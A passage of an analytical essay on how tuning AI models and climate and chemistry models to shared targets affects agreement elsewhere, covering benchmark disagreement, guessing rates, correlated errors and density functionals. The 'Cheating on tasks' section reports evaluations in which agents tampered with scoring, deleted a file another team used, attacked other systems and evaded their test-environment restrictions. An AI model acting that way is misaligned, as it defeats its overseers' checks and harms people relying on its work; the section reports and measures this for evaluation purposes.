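Here θ is the model's overall strength and β is how easy the question is. The distance *d* is small when the model does better on that question than we would expect from θ and β alone. The last term, δ, is the model's advantage or disadvantage on questions with a particular correct answer, such as "yes" or "B".

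Leaving δ out of the scores moved Phi from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. The DeepSeek model may have lost marks because of the answer format, as an unpractised model does, but the new order is not necessarily right. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues compared the rankings of 17 models with those from a method that scores the text of each option and ignores its letter. A similar adjustment lowered the correlation between the two rankings from 0.98 to 0.88.

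### Swapping one model for another in research

When a scientist uses a language model to classify texts, it matters which texts the model gets wrong. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, February 2026) examined what happens when researchers treat models with good scores as interchangeable.

They began with published answers to two benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and GPQA, which has 448 expert-level science questions. Every model had received the same prompts and chosen its answers without randomness. Pairs of models that scored above 60 per cent gave different answers to 16 to 38 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17 to 32 per cent of the GPQA questions.

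Some of this disagreement comes from differences in score. A model that scores 62 per cent and one that scores 75 per cent must disagree on at least 13 per cent of the questions. The largest rates of disagreement also become impossible as scores rise, because two models that each score 90 per cent can disagree on at most 20 per cent of the questions. But Yang and Wang also found substantial disagreement between the models with the closest scores.

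They used a simulation to show how such differences can distort research. In 10,000 imaginary patient records, a new drug raises the log-odds of an allergic reaction by 1.0. Three imaginary annotators read the records and mark who had a reaction, and a researcher estimates the drug's effect from their labels.

| Annotator's mistakes | Accuracy (%) | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
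| Gets 15% of labels wrong at random | 85.0 | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions with the drug, 1% without it | 93.6 | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions with the drug, 30% without it | 93.8 | 1.43 |

The two more accurate annotators have nearly equal scores, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. The least accurate annotator comes closer to the truth than the one with 93.6 per cent accuracy, because its mistakes are unrelated to who took the drug.

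Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with eight language models in place of the human annotators. The first was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren, in which trained raters had scored the children's essays. The original estimate of the programme's effect on social studies essays was 0.44. With the language models as raters, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. All of these showed a clear benefit, but the largest was 84 per cent higher than the smallest.

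The models' scores also shared a tendency to give a smaller effect than the human raters' scores. Bias against the children in the programme could explain this, but so could random scoring mistakes, which shrank the estimate in the simulation. Closer agreement with the human raters didn't guarantee a closer estimate of the effect. Gpt-oss-120B's scores correlated most strongly with the raters' scores, at 0.73, but Gemma-3-27B, at 0.65, came closest to the original effect.

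The other study concerned economic news on Russian state television. The original researchers found that reports linked Russian officials with good news more often than with bad, a difference of 0.24 in probability. Some of the eight models, including Gpt-oss-120B, reproduced this result. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B produced the opposite result, in which the reports appeared to blame officials for bad news more than they credited them with good. Gemma and Gpt-oss-120B classified half of the news items differently.

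Gemma came closest to the human result in one study and contradicted it in the other, so a researcher could not simply have picked the best model. Whether a news report credits an official is partly a matter of interpretation, and crowdsourced workers produced the original labels, so either set of labels could be wrong.

However, the two repeated studies do not compare models with equal scores. The eight models ranged from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, and their benchmark results were probably far apart. The experiment shows that the choice of model can change a scientific result, but not how much the result would differ between two models with equal scores. Researchers can test this on their own data by repeating the analysis with several strong models and checking a sample of the labels by hand.

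### Answers that depend on the wording

A benchmark normally asks each question in one form, but users phrase the same request in many ways. For *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues therefore had a language model reword the questions in six benchmarks and kept the versions that other models judged equivalent. People who checked a sample agreed with these judgements about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested more than 20 models on at least five wordings of each question.

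Let *A* be the share of a question's wordings that a model answers correctly. If a user tries five wordings, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − *A*)⁵, and the chance that all five are correct is *A*⁵. Suppose one model answers half of the questions correctly in every wording and the other half in none, while another has an even chance on every wording of every question. Both average 50 per cent. The first model gets all five wordings right on half of the questions and none right on the rest. The second gets at least one right on 97 per cent of questions and all five right on 3 per cent.

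Among 118 pairs of real models whose averages were within 2 points of each other, 53 per cent changed order depending on whether one correct answer out of five was enough or all five had to be correct. The arithmetic for two attempts makes this less surprising. In that case the two measures add up to twice the average, so if two models have the same average, the one that leads on one measure trails by the same amount on the other.

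Both gaps exceeded 2 points in only 11 of the 118 pairs. The largest reversal was between two 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, whose average MMLU scores were within 0.1 points of each other. Llama 3 was 10.0 points ahead when all five answers had to be right and 9.3 points behind when one was enough. A programmer who can test each answer and try again would do better with Llama 3.1, but Llama 3 would suit a system that acts on every answer unchecked.

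Rewording hardly affects comparisons between models whose scores are far apart. Ranking the models by ordinary accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by their average over all wordings, with a Kendall's τ of 0.90 to 0.99.

Some of the disagreement that Yang and Wang found between models' benchmark answers may reflect unstable answers rather than lasting differences in what the models know. They argued that the disagreement must be systematic, because the prompts were fixed and the models' answers involved no randomness. In the experiment, however, two answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same wording of a question from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed in correctness 6.6 per cent of the time, and answers to different wordings differed 17.2 per cent of the time. Instability is a less likely explanation for a gap like the one between Phi and the DeepSeek model on adjective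 order, 92 against 56 per cent over 250 questions.

### Guessing when a model does not know

Ordinary accuracy gives a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that does take this into account. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models independently. Its guessing rate, which it calls the hallucination rate, is

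wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The main result of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. High accuracy can offset frequent guessing in this score, so compensation can occur within a single benchmark. In an earlier edition, GPT-6 Astra, at high effort, had a net score of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43. Fable 5.1 answered 67 per cent of the questions correctly, so it must have answered about 24 per cent wrongly. Its guessing rate, the share of the questions it failed to get right that it answered wrongly, was therefore roughly 73 per cent. Claude models had the three highest accuracy figures, the lowest of which was 65 per cent. GPT-6 Astra therefore got no more than 65 per cent right, and its guessing rate cannot have been much above 60 per cent.

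A year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first because it rarely guessed, while the OpenAI and xAI models ranked high mainly because of their accuracy.

On the current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67, which implies a guessing rate of about 57 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has a guessing rate of 4 per cent. Both models have ranked first on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of knowledge, science, coding and office work. Carbon held first place in late October 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November.

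Carbon gives fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2, but also fewer right ones. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets 79 right and about 12 wrong. Carbon gets at most 4 wrong, but it can't have got more than about 65 right, because its net score was not among the three highest. Users may prefer Fable 5.2 if they can check the answers, and Carbon if they can't.

The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, explains some of the gap. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis gave Carbon's rate at high effort as 11 per cent. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the benchmark that month, so results from different editions are not comparable. Still, Carbon's two results differ by 7 points, while the gap to Fable 5.2 is around 50.

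Guessing rates are published, so developers could start tuning their models to them, and guessing would then no longer be an off-target quantity. Memorised questions probably don't explain the differences, because net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

### Cheating on tasks

Agents, models that carry out tasks by using software, can also differ in whether they follow the rules. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, a model asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

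Rates for the 20 models ran from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. The models at the two extremes may also differ widely in ability, so comparing them reveals little about models with equal scores. The three models that led the Intelligence Index in mid-November make a fairer comparison. Their ranks, and the guessing rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, come from two November 2026 posts by Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*.

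| Model | Rank on Intelligence Index | Guessing rate (%) | Cheating rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | about 57 | 4.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 | 59 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | no figure | 8.0 |

Ranks do not show how many points separate the models, but the top models' scores are often close. Earlier in 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the index, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59, and Kimi K3 scored 57, according to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*.

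Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra guess about equally often, but Fable's cheating rate is five times as high. That difference is less certain than it looks, because each rate is an average over only 25 scenarios. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others has a rate of 4 per cent, so a single scenario could account for the difference between these two models. A single scenario could not account for all of the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

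Another set of tests found smaller differences. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran each model 475 times in cybersecurity exercises and counted how often it broke the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Even with that many runs, the difference of 3.5 percentage points between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance.

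But the models cheated in different ways. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet for solutions, while the Claude models got around the restrictions of their test environment. The institute attributes cheating partly to how companies train their models, not just to how capable the models are. Two models with the same cheating rate may need different safeguards, since cutting off internet access would stop a model from looking up solutions but not from evading its other restrictions.

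## Do shared benchmarks explain why language models make the same mistakes?

Models with equal scores can disagree on many questions, but when two models miss the same question, they often give the same wrong answer. Tuning to the same benchmarks could cause these shared errors, but so could several other things the models have in common.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors in three datasets. The first contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, taken from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The second contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, taken from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For the third, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well each of 60 CVs fitted each of 30 job descriptions, a total of 1,800 pairs.

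For each pair of models on the leaderboards, the researchers took the questions both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They left out questions both answered correctly so that two models wouldn't look alike just because both were accurate.

Each HELM question has three wrong options, so models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual average was 60 per cent. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, random choice would lead to agreement 12.7 per cent of the time, and the actual average was 42.3 per cent.

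More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, the fitted rate at which they give the same answer is about 60 per cent. The rate rises to about 74 per cent if both models are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also made more similar errors when rating CVs, where Kim and colleagues compared the models' ratings with a human's.

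### A stricter comparison with chance

Two models may agree more often than random choice would predict just because they favour the same letters, for example if both tend to answer "C" when unsure. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, allowed for this by keeping each model's mix of wrong letters and shuffling which questions they belonged to. The comparison covered GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, the expert-level science test.

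*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applies a similar shuffle to three models that answer questions about images.

| Models compared | Same wrong answer when both err (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, average pair | 42 | 13 |
| HELM, average pair | 60 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 (15 questions both missed) | 67 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (14 questions) | 71 | 38 |
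| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 (12 questions) | 50 | 27 |
| Three image models | 64–74 | 26–27 |

Ding's samples are tiny, and the result for Opus could be due to chance (p = 0.07). But the image models show a gap of similar size on a benchmark of 1,500 questions, so letter habits are unlikely to explain most of the agreement. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) did find a shared letter preference across 24 models, but it depended mostly on one very small model.

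### Why a vote among models helps less than expected

Shared errors limit what people gain by asking several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 new multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60 per cent, because it describes all the models that failed a question rather than pairs of models. If the 87 per cent includes questions that only one model missed, it is higher as a result, because each of those questions counts as full agreement.

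The most popular answer among the 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 per cent. The models averaged about 75 per cent. If their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the most popular answer was often a wrong one that most of the others shared.

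*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar result for models that judge text. It estimated that a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, more than 50 times as often as expected if their errors were independent.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. The strongest models formed a cluster, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison includes correct answers, and models with high scores must agree on most of those, so the cluster doesn't show that strong models make the same mistakes.

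### Separating similar errors from frequent errors

Two models can share many errors because their errors are alike or simply because both are often wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated these in an experiment in which 15 open models judged whether claims were true. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that two models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

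*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The term *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the rest comes from the correlation. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both will accept the same false claim in 4 + 5.8 = 9.8 per cent of cases. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent, but halving both error rates while ρ stays at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2 per cent.

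Tuning to a benchmark could therefore make two models more likely to agree when both are wrong, yet reduce the number of questions on which they give the same wrong answer, if it also made them more accurate. When both models were wrong, they agreed more often on the HELM leaderboard than on Hugging Face's. But they gave the same wrong answer on 9.2 per cent of all questions on HELM, compared with 17.7 per cent on Hugging Face.

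Gorbett and colleagues then compared pairs of models from the same family, such as two versions of Llama, with pairs from different families. For each model, they used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims classified as true for both models was only slightly lower across families (8.9 per cent) than within them (9.8 per cent). With another kind of probe, it was higher across families (8.9 per cent) than within them (8.4 per cent).

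The probes may have added some correlation, because Gorbett and colleagues trained them on the same examples. But *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a similar result in the models' own answers. Among 15 models from nine families, the correlation on a mixture of tests was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them.

Most of the correlation therefore comes from something that different families have in common. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that some claims, such as popular misconceptions, are hard for every model, but they did not test this. Shared benchmarks and the public web text that most companies train on would also affect every family.

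### What each possible cause predicts

| Possible cause | What we should see if it matters |
|---|---|
| Shared benchmark targets | Models tuned to the same benchmark share more mistakes on unrelated questions than similar models tuned to different ones |
| Shared pretraining data | Models already share mistakes before fine-tuning, and share more of them if they have more text in common |
| Training on another model's outputs | Models repeat unusual mistakes of the model that produced their training text |
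| Tempting wrong options | People choose the same wrong options, and models agree less when they have to write their own answers |
| Faulty answer keys | Experts side with the models against the key, and agreement on "errors" falls once they correct it |

All five could make accurate models look more alike, so Kim and colleagues' main finding does not distinguish between them.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and copied outputs

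According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), fine-tuning removes some of the factual errors that models learn from their pretraining text, including common misconceptions. Models trained on the same text could therefore learn the same mistakes, but fine-tuning does not necessarily make the problem worse.

Fine-tuned models seem to make more similar errors. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a similarity measure that is 0 when two models are no more alike than their accuracy predicts and 1 when they are identical. Similarity rose with accuracy, and it rose faster among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. One Falcon model and a Llama model of similar accuracy had a similarity of 0.04 before this fine-tuning and 0.17 after.

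Goel and colleagues suggest that developers used similar instruction data. Some of that data may also have prepared models for the same benchmarks or come from the same older model, and the comparison does not separate these possibilities.

Models also converge where no answer is wrong and no shared benchmark is likely to reward a particular choice. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name something from each of 95 categories, and also to pick any word. The models gave "oak" 95 per cent of the time when asked for a tree, and "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time when asked for any word. Word frequency does not explain the most popular answers, since only 14 of the 96 were more common in general use than every other answer to the same prompt.

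In the open models whose intermediate versions Parikh could test, the largest step towards the common answers came with fine-tuning on example responses. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, controlled the examples used in this stage and found that the examples could reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. Models that had only been pretrained also converged when given suitable prompts. These results suggest that pretraining creates a common tendency and fine-tuning strengthens it. However, they concern acceptable answers, and convergence on mistakes may work differently.

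There is less evidence on whether models trained on more of the same text share more mistakes, because companies rarely publish their training data. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) offers an indirect test, in which several models wrote wrong options for exam questions. The models' options were more like one another's than like those written by people. The most similar options came from the Qwen models, which probably share training data.

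Copying is equally hard to trace. On HELM, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Agreement that close is hard to explain by similar web text alone and suggests an undisclosed connection. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) warns that developers who train on the outputs of several models may gain little variety, because those models already resemble each other. A direct test would be to look for the rare mistakes of a known "teacher" model in the models trained on its answers.

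### Tempting options and faulty keys

Exam writers choose wrong options that will tempt people, and models may choose them for similar reasons. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) reports a moderate correlation between the probability that models assign to wrong options and how often students choose them. Small models resembled the students about as much as large ones did, so the appeal of these options does not readily explain why more accurate models make more similar errors.

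Language models still fail on the same questions when the answer options are removed. When Chen asked GPQA questions without options, every model tested got the same 12.7 per cent of them wrong, a larger share than with options. Part of the increase is due to guessing, because with four options, at least one model in a large group will probably guess right. Chen's figure also includes questions on which the models gave different wrong answers, so it does not show how much of their agreement on the same wrong answer depends on the options.

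Some apparent errors are grading errors. On 6 of 198 GPQA questions in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Two of the six answers were correct but written in a different form from the one in the answer key. The other four came from shared habits, such as giving an energy per mole where the key gave it per gram.

Manrique and colleagues examined the five legal questions that all 15 models missed. One depended on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine. On the remaining two, the right answer was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a more specific option.

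Faulty answer keys could even produce the link between accuracy and similar errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 of 100 questions, and two models give the right answer to all three. Both are scored as making the same mistake each time. If both models are marked wrong on 30 questions in total, these three make up a tenth of them. If both are marked wrong on only 6, the three make up half, so the better models appear to make more similar mistakes.

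Errors in the answer key may matter a good deal on some benchmarks. The audit of image models found 134 questions, 8.9 per cent of the benchmark, on which every model with a readable answer chose the same option but the key gave a different one. An earlier human check found faulty labels at a similar rate, though not necessarily on the same questions. Human ratings can have the same effect. If the person who rated the CVs misjudged one, every model that judged it correctly would appear to err in the same direction.

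Goel and colleagues' results suggest that faulty answer keys don't fully explain why models make similar errors. If faulty keys were the main reason, models should be much more alike on the questions that almost all of them miss, but they were only slightly more alike on those questions. Researchers could settle the question for HELM by having experts correct the answer key and then repeating Kim and colleagues' comparison.

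### What a benchmark can teach

Speech recognition provides the clearest evidence that models can learn a benchmark's mistakes. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) tests whether models transcribe what a speaker says or what the benchmark's reference transcript contains. Some models matched the reference far more often than expected by chance, even where it differed from the recording. The effect often weakened with new speakers, so the models had learned something fairly specific to the benchmark.

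When models learn mistakes from a benchmark's answer key, those mistakes are scored as correct on that benchmark. Kim and colleagues' measure would therefore miss them, since it counts only answers scored as wrong under the key. They should be easier to detect on other questions or with a corrected key.

Models share errors even on questions outside any standard benchmark. The Colombian questions were new, so the models could not have memorised them, although practice on other multiple-choice tests may still have influenced their answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. But forecasts are a poor test of shared mistakes. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 10 per cent chance and it happens, both have a large error in the same direction, though neither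 has made a mistake.

### An experiment that could isolate the target

No study appears to have isolated the effect of benchmark tuning on shared errors. Kim and colleagues did not measure how heavily developers had tuned each model to benchmarks, and the model families that Gorbett and colleagues compared may all have been tuned to the same ones.

To isolate the effect of a shared benchmark, researchers could take about ten models pretrained on different text and make three copies of each. They would train the first copy of every model on practice material for the same benchmark, and the second on an equal amount of practice material for a benchmark that differed from model to model. The third copy would get no extra training. All the copies would then write free-form answers to unrelated questions, and experts would check the answer key.

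If the copies trained toward a common target gave the same wrong answers more often than the copies trained toward different targets, the common target would be the likely cause. The copies with no extra training would show how much the models agreed at the start. People should write the material for the extra training, because models trained on text from one language model might pick up its mistakes. The researchers would also have to compare copies of similar accuracy, since the extra training could change how often the models are wrong.

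The test would need many questions. With about 14 jointly missed questions per pair, as in Ding's comparison, even a difference of 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 such questions, a difference of 5 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

Parts of this experiment have already been done. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compares ways of choosing pretraining text. Choosing text to match a common set of benchmarks gave the best results on those benchmarks but only the third best on others. The comparison measured accuracy and didn't test whether the models made the same mistakes.

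Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also fine-tuned 56 models on the same multiple-choice practice questions. An easy first step would be to compare those models' wrong answers on an unrelated test before and after fine-tuning. Researchers would still need models fine-tuned for different targets to separate the effect of a shared target from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

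## When does agreement on the target carry over to other questions?

Agreement on a target carries over to another quantity to the extent that the two were correlated across the models before tuning. If models that simulated more past warming also projected more future warming, tuning them all to match the observed past would bring their projections closer together. If the two were unrelated, the projections would stay as far apart as before. Most real cases lie between these extremes, and a short calculation shows how much agreement to expect.

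### How much disagreement tuning removes

Let *y* be the tuning target and *z* an off-target quantity, such as past and future warming or the scores on two benchmarks. Before tuning, both vary from model to model, with a correlation ρ. To keep the formulas short, measure each as a distance from its average, in units of its own standard deviation. The best straight-line prediction of *z* from *y* is then ρ*y*, and

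*z* = ρ*y* + *e*,

where *e* is the part of *z* that *y* does not predict. In these units the variance of *z*, the square of its standard deviation, is 1. The term ρ*y* contributes ρ² of that, so *e* contributes the remaining 1 − ρ².

Suppose also that *y* and *z* are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, and *e* is equally spread out whatever the value of *y*. If every model now has the same *y*, the term ρ*y* is the same for all of them and only *e* still varies. The standard deviation of *z* falls from 1 to

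√(1 − ρ²).

A correlation of 0.5 narrows the spread by 13 per cent, to √0.75 (0.87) of its original size, and a correlation of 0.9 narrows it by 56 per cent, to √0.19 (0.44).

| Correlation before tuning | Spread of *z* that remains (%) | Narrowing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 87 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 71 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 56 |
| 0.99 | 14 | 86 |

Models can therefore agree perfectly on the target and keep nearly all their disagreement about another quantity. Even if the two quantities have a correlation of 0.7 across models, which many researchers would call strong, most of the disagreement remains. Halving it takes a correlation of about 0.87.

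The formula can fail when the quantities don't follow bell curves. The nine imaginary climate models described earlier don't, because they combine three evenly spaced forcings with three sensitivities. Their past warming has a correlation of about 0.7 with the warming each would show under 6 watts per square metre of greenhouse forcing and no aerosols, so the formula predicts that matching the past would narrow the spread of future warming by 29 per cent. But the three models that match a past warming of 0.8 K include one of each sensitivity, so their future warming is as spread out as that of all nine.

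The formula also treats tuning as selection, in which modellers build many versions and keep the ones with the right *y*. Adjusting each model can have a different effect. Suppose that every team uses the same kind of adjustment, and that raising *y* by one unit this way raises *z* by *k* units. The spread of *z* afterwards is

√(1 + *k*² − 2*k*ρ).

With a shared adjustment, the spread of *z* is smallest when *k* equals ρ. It is then √(1 − ρ²) times the original spread, the same as with selection. If *k* is 0, the adjustment makes the models agree on the target but leaves their disagreement on *z* unchanged. If ρ is 0.5 and *k* is 1.5, the spread of *z* grows by 32 per cent.

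Some training on benchmark-like material seems to have a *k* close to 0. For example, Singh and colleagues' fine-tuning on Chatbot Arena requests hardly changed MMLU scores.

### Why the tuned models are a poor guide to the correlation

Anyone who wants to use the formula needs ρ, and the tuned models cannot supply it. If they all have exactly the same *y*, there is no variation in *y* to compare with *z*. If tuning is imperfect and leaves a fraction *u* of the original spread in *y*, the correlation among the tuned models is

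ρ*u* / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²*u*²).

If the true ρ is 0.9 and tuning leaves a fifth of the spread in the target, the correlation among the tuned models is 0.38. An analyst who looked only at those models would think the target was only weakly related to *z*, even though tuning had already removed more than half of the disagreement about *z*.

The same effect limits what we can conclude from D'Amour and colleagues' 100 BERT models. The models' scores on the target test were nearly equal and barely predicted their scores on the grammar test, so the target test would be little help in choosing among them. It might still be useful for comparing models that differ more.

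To estimate the correlation ρ, researchers need models that nobody has tuned to the target. Climate scientists can create them by varying a model's parameters without regard to the warming record, as Gettelman and colleagues did with about 260 versions of CAM6. These versions all share one model's structure, so the correlation across them may differ from the correlation across models from different modelling centres.

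A narrow spread in *z* also doesn't rule out an error that all the models share. The formula describes how much the models differ from one another, and a shared error moves them all together. Suppose the untuned models' projections have a standard deviation of 1 K, and every model omits a process that will add 1 K of warming. The real warming is then one standard deviation above the models' average, well within their range. If tuning narrows the spread to 0.44 K without moving the average, the real warming is 2.3 standard deviations above the average, so the models appear to exclude the right answer even though their average error hasn't changed.

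### Molecules with good energies and poor densities

Chemists have argued over a similar problem with density functionals, which they use to calculate the properties of molecules. The behaviour of a molecule's electrons determines its energy, but the exact equations are too hard to solve for most molecules. Density functional theory avoids these equations by using a theorem that the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point in space, is enough to determine the energy. A functional is the rule that turns a density into an energy. An exact one exists, but nobody knows it, so chemists have devised hundreds of approximations. *Quantifying Density Errors in DFT* (Sim, Song and Burke, 2018) reports that more than 30,000 papers a year use them.

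A program that uses an approximate functional searches for the electron density with the lowest energy, so it produces both a density and an energy. Developers have mostly cared about the energy. Some derived their functionals from known physical constraints, while others tuned a flexible formula without using the density as a target. *Studies of electron density lead to discovery of disturbing trends* (2017), a press release from the Nesmeyanov Institute in Moscow, describes the usual procedure as setting about 20 parameters to get the best energies and shapes for a few hundred molecules at most.

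Medvedev, Bushmarinov and colleagues (2017), in *Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional*, tested the densities from 128 functionals, old and new. They used 14 atoms and ions with two, four or ten electrons, small enough for a much more accurate method to provide reference densities. A later abstract by Medvedev lists the three features they compared: the density itself, how steeply it changes from place to place, and its Laplacian, which measures how it curves.

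The densities moved closer to the reference until the early 2000s and then further from it, although developers were still reporting better energies. According to the press release, a large fraction of the modern functionals did worse than those of 1974. The best functionals all came from theory, while the worst either dated from before 1985 or were heavily fitted. *A conundrum for density functional theory* (2017), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, warned in its subtitle of "the right results for the wrong reasons".

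A functional can give an accurate energy from an inaccurate density if its errors cancel. Sim and colleagues split the error in a computed energy into the error the functional would make even with the exact density and the error that comes from using its own density. For the energy released when a hydrogen atom gains an electron, a functional called PBE0 is wrong by only 0.6 kilocalories per mole. With the exact density it would be wrong by −5.0, but using its own density adds about 5.5. Errors can also cancel in a functional that its developers did not fit to data, such as the related functional PBE, which has almost no error for the hydrogen atom itself because errors of 0.4 and −0.4 cancel.

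### Were the ions a fair test?

Kepp (2017), in *Comment on "Density functional theory is straying from the path"*, objected that the reversal depended on nine functionals, all from one research group and nearly all from 2011 and 2012. Other recent functionals did well, and the study included few from after 2012. This is a good reason not to blame the whole field, but it does not rebut the criticism of those nine functionals.

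Kepp also questioned the choice of ions. Ten of the 14 atoms and ions had charges between +3 and +8. Electrons in such ions are packed far more tightly than in ordinary chemistry, where the net charge on an atom rarely exceeds 2. A functional could describe these ions badly and still be reliable for every molecule a chemist is likely to study. But the exact functional would be right for these ions too, so the test is fair if the aim is to approach it.

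A more damaging point is that Medvedev and colleagues changed both the quantity and the system, taking densities from ions and energies from published tests on molecules. Their result therefore cannot show whether the fitted functionals are inaccurate for densities in general or only for highly charged ions. To separate the two, Kepp calculated the energy needed to remove two electrons from six of the ions and compared the errors with those in the density. For most of the methods he tried, the two errors grew together almost linearly as the charge increased. M06-2X did well on both, although it had ranked very low in the original study, mainly because of the Laplacian.

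Sim and colleagues think that any such ranking is arbitrary, because there are endless ways to measure the difference between two densities. They illustrate this with M11, a functional that had ranked poorly. In a helium atom, M11's density equals the exact density at six distances from the nucleus. If the measure uses only those six distances, M11 has no error and beats the other 127 functionals. Nobody would adopt that measure, as they acknowledge, but several reasonable measures also change the order.

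Sim and colleagues propose judging a density by how much its errors change the energy. On this measure, they found no evidence that fitted functionals have worse densities, and the density errors in all the systems that Medvedev and colleagues studied were too small to matter. The measure suits chemists who want energies, but it is less suitable for deciding whether success on energies carries over to other properties, because density errors count only if they affect the energy. Sim and colleagues accept that other properties may need other measures. For example, a chemist predicting certain magnetic measurements needs the right density at the nucleus.

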